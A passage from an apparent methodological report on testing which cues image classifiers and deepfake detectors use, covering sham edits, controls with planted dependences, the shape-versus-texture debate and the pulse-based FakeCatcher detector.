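Testing an edit at several strengths helps show whether its effect matters in practice. If the score starts to move at strengths found in real inputs, the cue probably matters for those inputs. If it moves only beyond that range, the evaluator has mostly learned how the system reacts to strange images. An edit can easily leave the natural range. Only 41 of 33,126 real photographs had a veil label of 0.5 or more, so the upper half of the veil knob's range covers lesions that rarely occur in the data. A sham at each strength is still useful,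 because damage from editing usually grows with strength too.

The opposite problem is an edit that does too little. A positive control checks for this by testing a system that certainly uses the cue, so a working test must find an effect. Two detectors that Mandelli and colleagues built to use only the peaks served as positive controls. Both lost most of their detections after the edit, so it can't have left all the peaks in place, and that can't be why some other detectors lost far fewer.

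Wang and Lu's results show how a test without a positive control can go wrong. In every pair they kept, removing the background cue from the picture lowered the score. But replacing the activity at the cue's location in a late layer usually changed the score very little, because other parts of the network carried the cue's influence by then. An evaluator who tested only that layer would have wrongly concluded that the classifier ignored the background. Replacing a larger region affected the score until somewhat later in the network, but this effect also faded.

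In these experiments, the cue was still in the picture and had already passed through the earlier layers, so the study's subtitle, *Image Classifiers Keep Using Visual Cues After They Are Removed*, is easy to misread.

### Reference classifiers with a planted cue

The strongest validation is to run the whole test on reference classifiers, some known to use the cue and others known not to. The evaluator then reports how often the test detects cue use in the classifiers that use it, and how often it wrongly reports cue use in those that don't.

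Both kinds of control are fairly easy to build around an existing detector. To make the detector depend on a cue, the evaluator can measure the cue in each input and add a multiple of that measurement to the detector's log-odds. Varying the multiple shows how weak a dependence the test can still find. To rule out use of the cue, the evaluator can filter it out of every input before the input reaches the detector. Any effect the test then finds must come from something else.

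Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, built 130 models, each designed to depend on a particular visual attribute, with 18 types of dependence in all. Each model combines a detector for an object, such as a bird, with a detector for an attribute, such as a beach in the background. If the object is present but the attribute is missing, the model lowers its score by a set factor. Other attributes include the object's colour or material and the age or gender of the person using it.

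The researchers used these models to evaluate an automated agent that searches for the attributes a classifier relies on. The agent is a language model that can generate images, edit them and run them through the classifier. It proposes an attribute, tests it and writes a conclusion. A second step generates new images with and without the attribute. If the classifier's scores do not separate the two sets well enough, the agent revises its conclusion and tries again, for up to ten rounds.

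When the planted dependence was strong, a language model acting as judge rated the agent's description closer to the truth than those of three simpler methods in 59% to 62% of comparisons, a modest advantage over the 50% that would indicate a tie. The agent did worse on planted dependences that are rare in real data, such as an apron detector that responds to aprons worn by men. Li and colleagues suspect that the priors of the agent's language model limit which dependences it tests.

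Ten more models had two planted attributes each. The agent found both attributes in four of the five models that required both, but in only one of the five where either was enough. The researchers think the agent tends to stop once it has found one.

All 130 models have a planted dependence, so they can't be used to measure how often the agent raises a false alarm. This gap is serious because the agent returns its best-fitting conclusion even if none passes its own check within ten rounds. The agent also found that CLIP, a model that matches images with text, recognises teachers partly by classroom backgrounds, and that the object detector YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. Li and colleagues confirmed that such descriptions predict the models' scores on new images. Both findings are plausible, but running the agent on models without a planted dependence would show how much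 to trust them.

#### Positive and negative controls for the melanoma audit

Rahman and colleagues trained their reference classifiers instead of programming them. In their first attempt to get a classifier that uses the veil, they trained one to separate the quarter of images with the highest veil labels from the quarter with the lowest. The audit did not identify the veil as this classifier's main feature in any of four sets of generated images, so the audit was invalid by their own rule.

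The reference classifier was at fault. Hardly any lesion had a veil, so the two groups differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in that feature. They differed by 1.22 in blood vessels and 1.12 in pigment network, and the classifier had apparently learned those differences. A positive control can therefore fail because its classifier does not use the cue it was built to use.

For the next set, the researchers paired each image labeled high for one feature with an image labeled low for it. The two images had the same diagnosis and differed by at least 2.14 standard deviations in the target feature and by at most 0.158 in any of the other six. The audit identified the right feature for all 16 classifiers trained on such pairs, four for each of four features. It also succeeded with all 12 classifiers trained on labels from the second feature detector. These covered only three features, because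 the fourth (areas where the lesion has regressed) yielded too few pairs.

A score of 16 out of 16 is weaker evidence here than 16 independent successes would be, because the four classifiers for each feature shared their training pairs. Sixteen independent successes would support, with 95% confidence, a success rate above 83%. Rahman and colleagues treat the feature as the unit of validation, and four successes out of four support a rate above only 47% at the same confidence level. The researchers also chose the paired design after the first one had failed, though they fixed the new rule before testing it.

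Eighteen classifiers trained on randomly shuffled melanoma labels served as negative controls. The audit's significance test still found a positive effect in 13% of the cases checked, and the rule for recognising a reference classifier would have accepted four of the 18 as pigmentation classifiers. A classifier trained on pigmentation is thus about 4.5 times as likely to pass as one trained on shuffled labels, so a pass is useful evidence but not proof.

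The size of the effect separated the groups better. After the researchers divided each effect by the spread of that classifier's scores, the average response to the pigmentation knob was 1.01 for the six main melanoma classifiers and 0.23 for those trained on shuffled labels. This adjustment was necessary because the first classifier trained on shuffled labels gave nearly the same score to every real photograph, so its weak response to the knobs had made it look like an ideal negative control.

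The audit's best-supported finding is that the classifiers respond to the pigmentation knob. All 15 classifiers trained on the original collection of photographs did so, as did all six trained on a second collection. The response to the knob for regressed areas did not replicate on the second collection.

### When the controls pass too

A criterion fixed in advance can still be too easy to meet. In *DiRGeo*, Ahtesham and Zhong (2026) studied image encoders, which turn a picture into a list of numbers. They made short sequences in which an object appears, moves into the scene, grows or changes colour. For each type of sequence, they trained a small network to recognise the direction in which the encoder's numbers shift as the picture changes.

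To test whether what this network learned depends on the kinds of object in its training pictures, the researchers refitted it without 40 of the 80 object categories and measured how much more accuracy it lost on the missing categories than on the others. They did this for five different selections of missing categories. They would count a case as dependent if the average extra loss and at least four of the five individual extra losses were positive.

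In the encoders' deepest layers, all 16 cases with real objects met this criterion. So did 16 of the 20 matched controls (80%), which replaced the real object with a blob or a scrambled or blurred object. A pass was therefore only 1.25 times as likely for a real case as for a control, so the criterion could not separate the two groups.

Chance alone probably does not explain why so many controls passed. If each of the five results were a coin toss, at most 19% of the controls would pass, or about four of the 20, though this estimate is rough because the five selections reuse the same images. The controls may have had a weak dependence, since a scrambled object probably keeps some colours typical of its category. The criterion is based only on whether a loss is positive, so a tiny dependence can pass as easily as a large one.

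The sizes of the losses were more informative. The average extra loss was between 5.0 and 14.0 percentage points for objects that appeared, moved in or grew, and between −0.6 and 4.2 for the controls. The losses for objects that changed colour, 2.4 to 4.1, fell within the controls' range. Ahtesham and Zhong treat the separation between the first group and the controls as descriptive because their criterion did not include the size of the loss. To confirm it fairly, researchers would need to set a minimum loss in advance and apply it to new images.

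### Encoded information and used information

Even a clear separation in this experiment would have shown only what the encoders represent, because the experiment did not include any classifier's verdicts. A network can contain information that does not affect its output, such as the shape count that Huang and Chang could read with a probe.

For example, suppose the last layer of a detector contains two numbers, g for the strength of a grid pattern and j for the strength of JPEG traces, and the detector computes its score as 1 − j. A probe can read the grid perfectly from g. But adding a grid to an image changes only g, so the score stays the same.

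Real networks have room for far more unused information. If a network describes an image with 768 numbers and scores it by a weighted sum of them, the numbers can change in 767 independent directions without affecting the score. A cue encoded along any of these directions can be read fully from the numbers but has no effect on the score. In practice, a cue's direction rarely matches one of these exactly, so the question is usually how much the cue affects the score.

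Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) finds a direction in the network's activity that separates images with a feature from other images, then calculates whether a small step in that direction would raise the score. Unlike a probe, TCAV takes the network's output into account. But it doesn't change the feature in an image, and the direction may also reflect other features that tend to occur with it.

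Rahman and colleagues' version of TCAV identified the right feature for 11 of the 16 paired reference classifiers, while the audit with generated images identified it for all 16. TCAV failed on all four classifiers that used a vision transformer, one of the two network designs in the set. It also passed the faulty veil classifier, because TCAV's example images came from the same labels and had the same imbalances. Part of its weakness came from the choice of layer. In two of the network designs they studied, only averaging and a weighted sum follow the last layer, so a step in a given direction has the same effect for every image. TCAV's score is the share of images for which that effect is positive, so at that layer it can only be 0 or 1.

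A network may still use a cue that a probe fails to detect. Wang and Lu point out that an edit can hide a cue from a simple probe without removing all of the cue's influence on the verdict. The network may encode the cue in a form that the probe cannot read, or later computations may already have incorporated its effect.

### Reading the real edit and the sham together

The evaluator should compare the real edit with the sham directly rather than test each against zero. Suppose the real edit lowers the average score by 0.030 and the sham lowers it by 0.020, each with a standard error of 0.014. Only the real edit's effect is statistically significant at the 5% level. But if the two results come from separate sets of images, the difference of 0.010 has a standard error of about 0.020, so there is no good evidence that the edits' effects differ. Applying both edits to the same images usually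 gives a more precise comparison.

The table below gives invented results for a detector that supposedly flags images because of a grid pattern. The real edit removes the grid, and the sham edit removes an equal amount of the frequency spectrum elsewhere. "No effect" means the confidence interval lies within an agreed margin of 0.03.

| Real edit | Sham edit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| effect (−0.24) | no effect (−0.01) | The detector uses the grid in these images, provided that the manipulation check found no change in other cues. |
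| effect (−0.24) | effect (−0.22) | There is no verdict on the grid. Editing alone can explain nearly all of the fall, so the evaluator needs a gentler edit. |
| no effect (−0.01) | no effect (−0.01) | The detector does not need the grid in these images, provided that the same edit worked on a positive control. It may still use the grid when other cues are missing. |
| no effect (−0.01) | effect (−0.22) | There is no verdict. The sham may have damaged something that the real edit spared, or removing the grid may have raised the score and cancelled the effect of editing. The evaluator needs a better-matched sham. |

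## Where tests built on human perception fail to transfer

Many of the edits that evaluators use on image classifiers, such as blurring a picture "to remove its texture" or scrambling it "to remove its shape", come from research on human vision, and so do their names. Evaluators often check an edit by looking at the result. That check is reasonable in experiments on people, but it can miss problems in tests on classifiers, which receive only numbers. An edit that hides a cue from people may leave it in the numbers, or may change something else that people would not notice.

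### How researchers infer which cue a person uses

Visual psychophysics studies how people's responses depend on controlled changes to what they see. *PsyPhy* (RichardWebster, Anthony and Scheirer, 2016) describes the usual method, in which the experimenter changes one property of a picture in small steps, such as how blurred it is, and plots how often people recognise the object at each step. If recognition falls steeply as blur increases but hardly changes as the colour fades, the experimenter infers that people were relying on the detail that blur removes, not on colour.

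Participants in perception tests usually have to choose from a fixed set of answers. This forced choice stops cautious people from lowering their scores by declining to guess, and it sets the chance of guessing correctly at 50% with two options and about 6% with sixteen. A correct answer can still be a lucky guess, so the interface in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) adds a "Cannot tell" button.

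Researchers comparing people with networks typically show people each picture only briefly. In *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022) showed pictures to adults and to 146 children and adolescents for 300 milliseconds each. They followed each picture with a mask of random noise to prevent after-images and limit how long people could keep processing it. Participants then pointed to one of 16 icons for everyday categories such as dog, car and chair. The networks were trained on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million photographs and 1,000 labels, more than a hundred of them for types of dog. People most naturally answer "dog", so researchers map the network's specific labels onto the 16 broad ones.

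This procedure relies on several assumptions about the observer. The experimenter can judge by eye what an edit changed because the participants have similar eyes. Participants already use the 16 categories. They also have a lifetime of experience with drawings, shadows and dirty windows, so an odd picture doesn't confuse them much. A mask can interrupt their processing. These assumptions are plausible for adults with normal sight, but each needs its own evidence when the observer is a machine.

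### A cat with an elephant's skin

In the best-known test of this kind, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues examined whether convolutional image networks, which scan a picture with small filters, recognise objects by shape or by texture (*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, 2018). They first removed texture by turning photographs into black silhouettes or line drawings. The networks did much worse than people on these pictures, but unfamiliarity could have explained the result because the networks had never seen such pictures in training.

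The researchers built cue-conflict images with style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. One image has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50, a standard network, gave the original cat photograph a 71% probability of being a tabby cat, but gave the combined image a 64% probability of being an Indian elephant.

They made 1,280 of these images from 160 pictures of objects and 48 of textures, using only source pictures that all four of their networks had classified correctly. Ten people saw each image for about a fifth of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons, after being told there was no right or wrong answer. (The main text gives 300 milliseconds, but the appendix gives 200, which fits the stated length of a trial.) The analysis kept only answers that matched either the shape or the texture. Of these, 95.9% of people's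 answers and 22.1% of ResNet-50's matched the shape. The other three networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%.

Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the networks were strongly biased towards texture. They then trained ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless for telling the categories apart. Its share of shape answers rose to 81%, so the texture preference came from the training pictures, not the network's design.

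Researchers still use this method. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) uses similar images to conclude that standard vision networks favour texture and that language guidance shifts them towards shape. *The Shape of Events* (2026) more cautiously reports that its own networks' preference shifted towards shape, without claiming that they rely less on texture.

### Removing cues instead of opposing them

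That caution is a response to a challenge from Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. A conflict test shows which cue a network follows when two cues indicate different classes. In an ordinary photograph of an elephant, however, both cues indicate an elephant, and the network might need either, both or neither to recognize it.

They also had three complaints about the images and the procedure. The transferred textures also carried colour and pieces of outline. The textures covered the background as well as the object, so a network that pools evidence across the picture had more texture than shape to use. People responded by clicking on icons that were essentially silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape.

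Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time from 800 ordinary photographs. They weakened texture with a bilateral filter, a blur that spares strong edges. They disrupted shape by cutting the picture into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A three-by-three grid breaks up the overall outline ("global shape"), and a six-by-six grid also breaks up the object's parts ("local shape"). Each of the twenty participants saw only one version of any given picture, for 200 milliseconds. They chose from written category names instead of icons, or clicked "not clear".

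The table gives the share of its original accuracy that each observer kept.

| Observer | Texture weakened | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% | 95% |
| CLIP | 95% | 96% | 76% | 98% |

Disrupting local shape reduced the standard ResNet-50's performance far more than removing texture did. Burgert and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, though better training can reduce this reliance, and that the networks are not inherently biased towards texture.

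The choice of pictures and categories probably made texture look less important than it usually is. Most of the 800 photographs were those a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, and they covered only 16 broad categories. A terrier without visible fur is still recognisably a dog, but it may be hard to tell from another breed of terrier. When the researchers analysed all 1,000 ImageNet classes separately, the average class kept 62% of its accuracy without texture and 24% without local shape. Local shape still mattered more in 88% of the classes, but the loss from weakening texture was nearly twice as large as in the main experiment.

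### What blurring and shuffling also change

Burgert and colleagues measured the side effects of their edits using two measures of texture (local contrast and high-frequency energy) and two of shape (how closely the edges and brightness gradients match those of the original). The averages below come from 800 ImageNet pictures, and 1 means no measured loss.

| Edit | Texture left | Shape left |
|---|---|---|
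| Bilateral filter | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Box blur | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Shuffling, six pieces per side | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Rotating the pieces in place | 1.00 | 0.29 |

None of the blurs removes only texture. The edits also differ in strength. The bilateral filter left about half of the measured texture, while shuffling left less than a fifth of the measured shape. Comparing the 80% for texture with the 28% for local shape therefore means comparing a moderate edit with a severe one.

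The figure of 1.00 for shuffling does not rule out a gain in texture, because the formulas cap both texture measures at 1. The sharp edges between shuffled pieces add high-frequency energy, which could produce such a gain.

The researchers tested how much these edges matter with a kind of sham edit. They copied the thin borders between pieces from a shuffled picture onto the unshuffled original. With eight pieces per side, the borders alone cut the standard ResNet-50 to 54% of its original accuracy, and full shuffling cut it to 7%. The borders could therefore account for about half of the loss. For ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, the borders lowered accuracy by only 9%, and full shuffling lowered it by 65%.

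Shuffling clearly does more than add lines, as Burgert and colleagues conclude, but the same lines can halve one network's accuracy and barely affect another's. Part of this effect may be a loss of shape, because the lines also interrupt some contours. Burgert and colleagues report this control only for networks, and not for the grid of six that they used to compare networks with people, so it is unclear how much of the gap between 28% and 76% comes from a difference in sensitivity to grid lines. Huang and colleagues' shuffling test on a detector of generated images needs the same control.

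The shape measures have a weakness too, because they depend on edges staying in exactly the same place. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) moved a photograph five pixels sideways. The shape scores dropped sharply, although the object was as recognisable as before. A manipulation check can show that an edit changed a statistic without showing how much useful information it removed.

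Jiang and colleagues tried to measure the damage done by a Gaussian blur and by a smooth warping of the picture on one scale. They described each picture with many simple pattern measurements, then found the combinations of these that best separated the 16 categories in unedited photographs. Separation is the spread between the category averages divided by the spread within the categories. The damage score is the fraction of separation that an edit removes, so an edit that lowers separation from 4 to 3 scores 1 − 3/4, or 0.25. They then compared the two edits at similar damage scores.

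All five convolutional networks kept less accuracy under the blur than under the warping, which again suggests that they rely on texture. Matching the doses may not explain the reversal, because the researchers also replaced both edits that Burgert and colleagues had used to compare people with networks. And they fitted the damage score to the same 800 photographs they later edited, so it may partly measure how much a picture differs from its original, regardless of what information was lost.

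Tests with conflict images suggest that models rely on texture, tests that remove cues suggest local shape, and removal tests with matched damage suggest texture. All three results may correctly describe what happened to particular pictures. Together they don't settle whether a model "uses texture", because that phrase doesn't specify the type of edit, its strength or the pictures.

### What a ratio leaves out

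The scoring in the original experiment also hides how well a network recognises each cue. Shape bias is the number of answers that match the shape, divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. Both score 80%, although the second recognises each cue ten times as often.

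This matters in practice because networks recognise the original images poorly. When Kim and colleagues let convolutional networks choose among all their labels, the networks named the shape 4% of the time and the texture 21% of the time, on average, so about 25 of every 100 images count towards the ratio. Geirhos and colleagues noted that many images seemed hard for both people and networks. They had checked that the networks recognised the source pictures, but a cue that is clear in its source can be unrecognisable after style transfer.

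Because shape bias is a ratio, it can also rise when a network gets worse at recognising both shapes and textures. If a network goes from recognising 20% of shapes and 60% of textures to recognising 15% of each, its shape bias doubles from 25% to 50%. Kim and colleagues saw something similar when they stored networks' numbers with fewer and fewer bits. Shape bias on the original images rose while ordinary accuracy fell.

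Restricting the labels changes the results further. Suppose a network ranks "rabbit" first, "cat" second and "dog" third for a picture with a cat's shape. If only "cat" and "dog" count as answers, the network is scored as recognising the cat. Restricting the labels raised average recognition from 4% to 20% for shape and from 21% to 30% for texture. ResNet-50's shape bias hardly changed, from 19% to 22%, but that of a ResNet-50 trained to resist deliberate tampering with pixels fell from 90% to 74%.

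People also had trouble with the images. Kim and colleagues asked 22 participants to name both the shape and the texture in each picture. They got 78% of the shapes right but only 42% of the textures. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures. People are unlikely to base their answer on a texture they cannot identify, so the 95.9% in the original experiment reflects both what people preferred and what they could make out.

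### Five assumptions that fail for a machine

Funke and colleagues offer a checklist for comparing people with machines. They advise researchers to isolate the property being compared, align the conditions for both, and separate mechanisms that are sufficient for a task from those that are necessary. They also advise researchers to test whether a result holds in other settings and to avoid interpreting machines in human terms. The texture dispute shows how each of several assumptions can fail, and tests of safety classifiers are vulnerable to the same failures.

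**A cue that people cannot see may still be present.** Burgert and colleagues used a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 2 pixels, which leaves about 29% of the strength of a pattern that repeats every 8 pixels. If a generator's grid repeats at that spacing and varies by 10 grey levels out of 255, about 3 levels remain after the blur. A person could easily miss that, but a program can still measure it, especially as the pattern repeats across the whole picture. Text has invisible cues too, such as the non-breaking spaces in the Czech essays. An evaluator should measure what remains of a cue instead of checking by eye.

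Some tests assume that people's categories match the machine's features. Style transfer was supposed to separate shape from texture, but it defines both by a network's internal activity. Kim and colleagues found that networks' recognition of the transferred "shape" tracked their recognition of line drawings but not of silhouettes. Style transfer had mostly carried over edges, which are only part of what people mean by shape.

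A study that Funke and colleagues re-examined made a similar assumption. Researchers cropped photographs until people could barely recognise the object, then trimmed them slightly more. People's recognition rate fell by 0.71 on average, while that of the vision programs fell by only 0.14. The researchers concluded that the programs lacked features critical for recognition. Funke and colleagues repeated the search, but chose the barely recognisable crops based on a network's performance instead of people's. The network's score then fell by 0.99. It was just as sensitive as people to small losses of information, but in different parts of the picture.

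Similar behaviour in networks and people can also mislead. Funke and colleagues mention a network that reproduced the "rotating snakes" illusion, in which a still picture seems to move. In people, the illusion requires small eye movements or blinks, and the network had neither.

**Test pictures may be less familiar to networks than to people.** People have seen silhouettes and sketches all their lives, but a network trained on photographs may never have seen one, so its errors on them may show only that they are unfamiliar. Familiarity may also explain part of ResNet-50's improvement from 28% to 62% with modern training. Such training often includes pictures with patches missing or pasted in from elsewhere. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that these resemble their own edits, which could have affected the results. A network trained on damaged pictures may handle shuffled ones better without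 relying any less on local shape in intact ones.

**The rule for accepting an answer matters, as does the choice of labels.** Burgert and colleagues counted a network's answer as correct only if the right category had a probability above 0.5. When they accepted the most probable category instead, the standard ResNet-50's score when local shape was disrupted rose from 28% to 36%. The ranking of the cues stayed the same, but an evaluator with a pass mark of 30% would have reached opposite verdicts under the two rules.

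**Display time limits people but not networks.** Experimenters limit viewing time to hold people to a quick first impression, which they take to resemble a network's single pass from input to output. *From Local Cues to Global Percepts* (2025) gives this reason for its time limit. But a network has the whole picture available throughout its computation, and no mask cuts that computation short. Funke and colleagues note that display time has no direct equivalent in a program that keeps no memory from one moment to the next. The 76% that people kept without local shape was measured at 200 milliseconds and would probably be higher with unlimited viewing, while the network's 28% does not depend on viewing time.

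Reaction times don't solve this problem. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) compares people's reaction times with the time used by a network that can vary how long it computes. Most human responses took one to two seconds. The study attributes much of that to finding the right label among ten on the screen and moving the mouse to it. A slow response may therefore reflect the layout of the buttons more than the difficulty of the picture.

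### The case for human-defined cues

Evaluators should keep using words like "shape" and "texture", because developers make their claims in such words and the people affected by a classifier need explanations they can understand. A photographer might be able to use a finding about blurred backgrounds to tell which pictures are at risk, but not the precise finding that a detector responds to energy between 0.05 and 0.25 cycles per pixel.

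Despite their criticisms, Kim and colleagues keep the human definitions of texture and shape and revise the test to fit them. They define texture as a pattern that repeats within patches of various sizes, and shape as geometric structure that does not repeat. They chose ten categories that people know mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that people know mainly by texture, such as strawberries. The shape images are white outlines on black, and the texture images are made of rearranged patches from inside the object. Each image shows only one cue, so the cues cannot conflict.

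People correctly named 99% of these shapes and 87% of these textures, while convolutional networks correctly named 46% and 63%. Both groups did far better than on the original images. The researchers also score the two cues separately, giving an image 1 if the network ranks the right label first among all its labels, 1/2 if second, and 1/100 if hundredth.

By this measure, the standard ResNet-50 scored 0.56 for shape and 0.57 for texture, so its strong preference for texture disappeared. The tamper-resistant network had a shape bias of 74% on the original images with restricted labels, but it scored 0.43 for shape and 0.50 for texture on this measure. It was worse than the standard network at using either cue, although its high shape-bias ratio had made it look unusually good at using shape.

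The repaired test is clearly better but has limits. It takes its shapes and textures from different categories, so equal scores do not show that a network weighs the two cues equally in a single picture. The categories also had to be distinctive. With less distinctive ones, none of the four kinds of training that should have increased shape preference had a statistically significant effect.

The validation is also somewhat circular. Kim and colleagues judge their test partly by whether it confirms what they expected each kind of training to do. Those expectations are sensible, but if one of them were wrong, a correct test would fail this check. Reference classifiers deliberately built to depend on shape or texture would be a better standard.

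### What carries over, and when to use signal terms

The methods of psychophysics transfer well even where its test materials do not. Matched pairs, graded changes, sham edits and positive controls work on any person or program that gives a response. Graded changes suit programs better than people, because a program can judge a thousand pictures without fatigue.

RichardWebster and colleagues show how to adapt a step that does depend on the observer. People recognise most objects best from a typical angle, so experimenters start from that view before they begin to distort the picture. A network may do best from some other angle. The researchers therefore search for the view that gets the strongest correct response from each network, and start there. (This choice makes a sham edit even more important, because a score that starts at its maximum can only stay the same or fall, whatever the edit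 changes.)

Whether to define an edit in human terms or in signal terms depends on the developer's claim. Signal terms describe an operation on the data that anyone can repeat exactly, such as "halve all energy above 0.25 cycles per pixel". They are the right choice when the developer claims that the system uses a low-level statistic, or when people cannot perceive the cue. The exchange of frequency bands between photographs and their regenerated copies was an edit of this kind, and its result does not depend on whether anyone can see the difference.

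Describing a change in human terms is appropriate when the claim is about something people perceive. The evaluator should then make the change by several different methods, because each has its own side effects. If the score changes with only one method, the cause is probably a side effect of that method.

Some claims mix how an image looks to people with what a program can measure in it. A developer might say that a detector flags portraits because the skin looks unnaturally smooth, and support this by showing that the skin in the flagged portraits has little fine detail. An evaluator can edit these portraits in two ways. The first edit restores the missing detail at a contrast too low for people to see, so the skin still looks smooth. The second makes the skin look rougher by strengthening coarser variations, such as blotches and shallow creases, without changing the fine detail. A group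 of people confirms how smooth each version looks, and a program measures the fine detail.

If the score falls only after the first edit, which changes the statistic, the detector uses the statistic but not the visible smoothness, and the developer's explanation will mislead anyone who tries to predict the detector's errors by looking at portraits. If the score falls only after the second edit, which changes the visible smoothness, the statistic poorly measured what the detector uses. If it falls after both, either cue may contribute, and the evaluator needs to test sham edits of the same strength that leave both cues unchanged before accepting the developer's claim.

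## Video detectors said to read a heartbeat

Binghamton University and the chip company Intel developed FakeCatcher to detect fabricated face videos. Its developers say it checks whether a face has a pulse, but the program receives only small changes in colour, which many things besides a heartbeat can cause.

### How a camera picks up a pulse

Each heartbeat pushes a little more blood into the skin of the face. Blood absorbs more light than the surrounding tissue, so the skin darkens very slightly, especially in green light. Hospital fingertip sensors measure the same effect by contact, a technique called photoplethysmography. Measuring it from ordinary video is called remote photoplethysmography, or rPPG.

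The program finds the face and averages the colour of a patch of skin in each frame, which gives three series of numbers, for red, green and blue. The simplest methods keep only the green series. To estimate heart rate, the program discards frequencies outside roughly 0.7 to 4 Hz (42 to 240 beats per minute) and takes the strongest one left, so a peak at 1.2 Hz means 72 beats per minute.

Skin also gets lighter and darker as the head moves, usually by much more than a heartbeat changes it. A widely used method called CHROM reduces this problem. It divides each colour by its average over the window, computes X = 3R − 2G and Y = 1.5R + G − 1.5B, and returns X − αY, where α is the standard deviation of X divided by that of Y. If all three colours brighten by 1%, X and Y both rise by 0.01. When such changes dominate, α is close to 1 and they cancel. If a heartbeat instead lowers red by 0.2%,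 green by 0.5% and blue by 0.3%, X rises by 0.004 and Y falls by 0.0035, so with α at 1 a change of 0.0075 remains.

This formula has no term for skin or blood, so if a video generator gives each frame a slightly different tint, that will show up in the trace too. To build a detector, a developer extracts traces from real and fabricated videos and trains a classifier to tell them apart. The classifier learns whatever differs between the two sets, whether or not that is a pulse.

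### What FakeCatcher's developers claimed

*FakeCatcher* (Ciftci, Demir and Yin, 2019) asserts that fabricated videos do not preserve biological signals, either across the face or over time. Binghamton University's *Best way to detect ‘deepfake’ videos?* quotes Ilke Demir, then at Intel, as saying that in deepfakes "there is no consistency for heartbeats and there is no pulse information". In November 2022, Intel announced a product based on the method, saying it assessed "blood flow" in the pixels of a video with 96% accuracy.

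The best version of the original detector divides the middle of the face into 32 areas and computes a CHROM trace for each over 128 frames, about four seconds. It arranges the traces and their frequency spectra as an image, which a small neural network classifies. The network correctly classified 96% of test videos from a collection whose fakes all came from one program, and 91% of those from a more varied set of 142 videos that the researchers had gathered online.

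To show that the biological signal mattered, Ciftci and colleagues trained the same kind of network on different inputs from the online videos. It was right 46.9% of the time with whole frames, 54.6% with cropped faces and 87.6% with the pulse maps. These results show that colour traces are a much better input than single pictures for a small network, but not that the useful part of the traces is a pulse. Traces from the background would have been a natural control because the background contains no biological signal, but the researchers gave that as their reason for not running their method on entire frames.

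One of the researchers' own tests suggests that something other than the heartbeat helps distinguish real videos from fakes. Given a real video and its fabricated counterpart, a simple measure of how well the traces from different parts of the face agree picked out the real one 95.2% of the time. It succeeded 88.5% of the time using only frequencies from 1.05 to 3.04 Hz, which cover most heart rates, and 94.9% of the time using only those above 4.68 Hz, or 281 beats per minute. A pulse has overtones above its basic rate, but they are weak, so they probably can't explain this result. The researchers also skipped some of the usual noise removal because the "noise" helped identify fakes. The technical article thus describes what the signal contains more openly than the publicity does.

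The BBC's *Intel's deepfake detector tested on real and fake videos* describes a 2023 trial of the product on about a dozen clips of Donald Trump and Joe Biden. The product caught all but one of the fakes but also flagged several real videos. Most of the fakes were real recordings with an altered mouth and voice, so the cheeks should still have had a real pulse, and a detector that relied on a missing pulse might have passed some of them as real. The trial can't show whether the product relies on a pulse, though, because it was tiny and the product also analyses eye movements.

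### Face swaps can keep a pulse

A face swap puts one person's face on a real video of someone else, called the driver. Whether a swap has a pulse is a question about cue validity, and answering it requires a separate record of the driver's heartbeat, which the usual deepfake collections don't include.

In *On using rPPG signals for DeepFake detection*, D'Amelio, Lanzarotti and colleagues (2023) started with uncompressed videos of eight people who had worn a pulse sensor. They swapped each face with every other and made strongly compressed copies of all the videos. Then they compared each colour trace's power near the true heart rate and its first overtone with its power at other frequencies.

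In the uncompressed videos, this ratio was higher for real faces than for swaps, by 1.5 decibels with a method that uses only the green channel and by 2.2 decibels with a more robust method. Some of the driver's pulse remained in the swaps. After compression, the difference disappeared with both methods.

On the uncompressed videos, a classifier did better when the researchers removed the heart-rate frequencies (0.75 to 4 Hz) than when they kept only those. On the compressed videos, where the pulse was hard to measure, keeping only the heart-rate frequencies generally worked better. If detection depended on the lost pulse, these frequencies should have been most useful in the uncompressed videos. The green-only method also gave the highest accuracy on uncompressed videos, although it recovered the pulse less well.

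D'Amelio and colleagues suggest that swapping leaves artifacts mostly outside the heart-rate band and that compression smooths these away. They think the remaining heart-rate signal may then contribute to detection. That is possible, but slow flicker or head movement can also produce signals in this band, and the researchers found no significant difference in pulse strength between the compressed real and swapped videos. They also caution that frequencies outside the band may carry other bodily signals, such as breathing.

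*Pulse or Provenance?* (Harraq and Aldwairi, 2026) cites an experiment as evidence that newer swaps can inherit a valid pulse from their driver. Researchers filmed twelve people in a studio, recorded some of their heartbeats with an electrocardiogram, and made 890 swaps with two methods. The heart rate they recovered from the real videos was off by an average of 1.8 beats per minute. For the swaps, compared with the driver's true heart rate, the average error was 1.9 with one method and 3.2 with the other.

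Everyone in the studio was sitting down, so similar resting heart rates could have made these errors look small. But the colour signals in the swaps also followed the drivers' signals over time, with a moderate correlation for one method and a strong one for the other. The swaps did carry a pulse, though it was noisier than in real videos. A detector that looked only for a plausible heart rate would have accepted many of these fakes as real.

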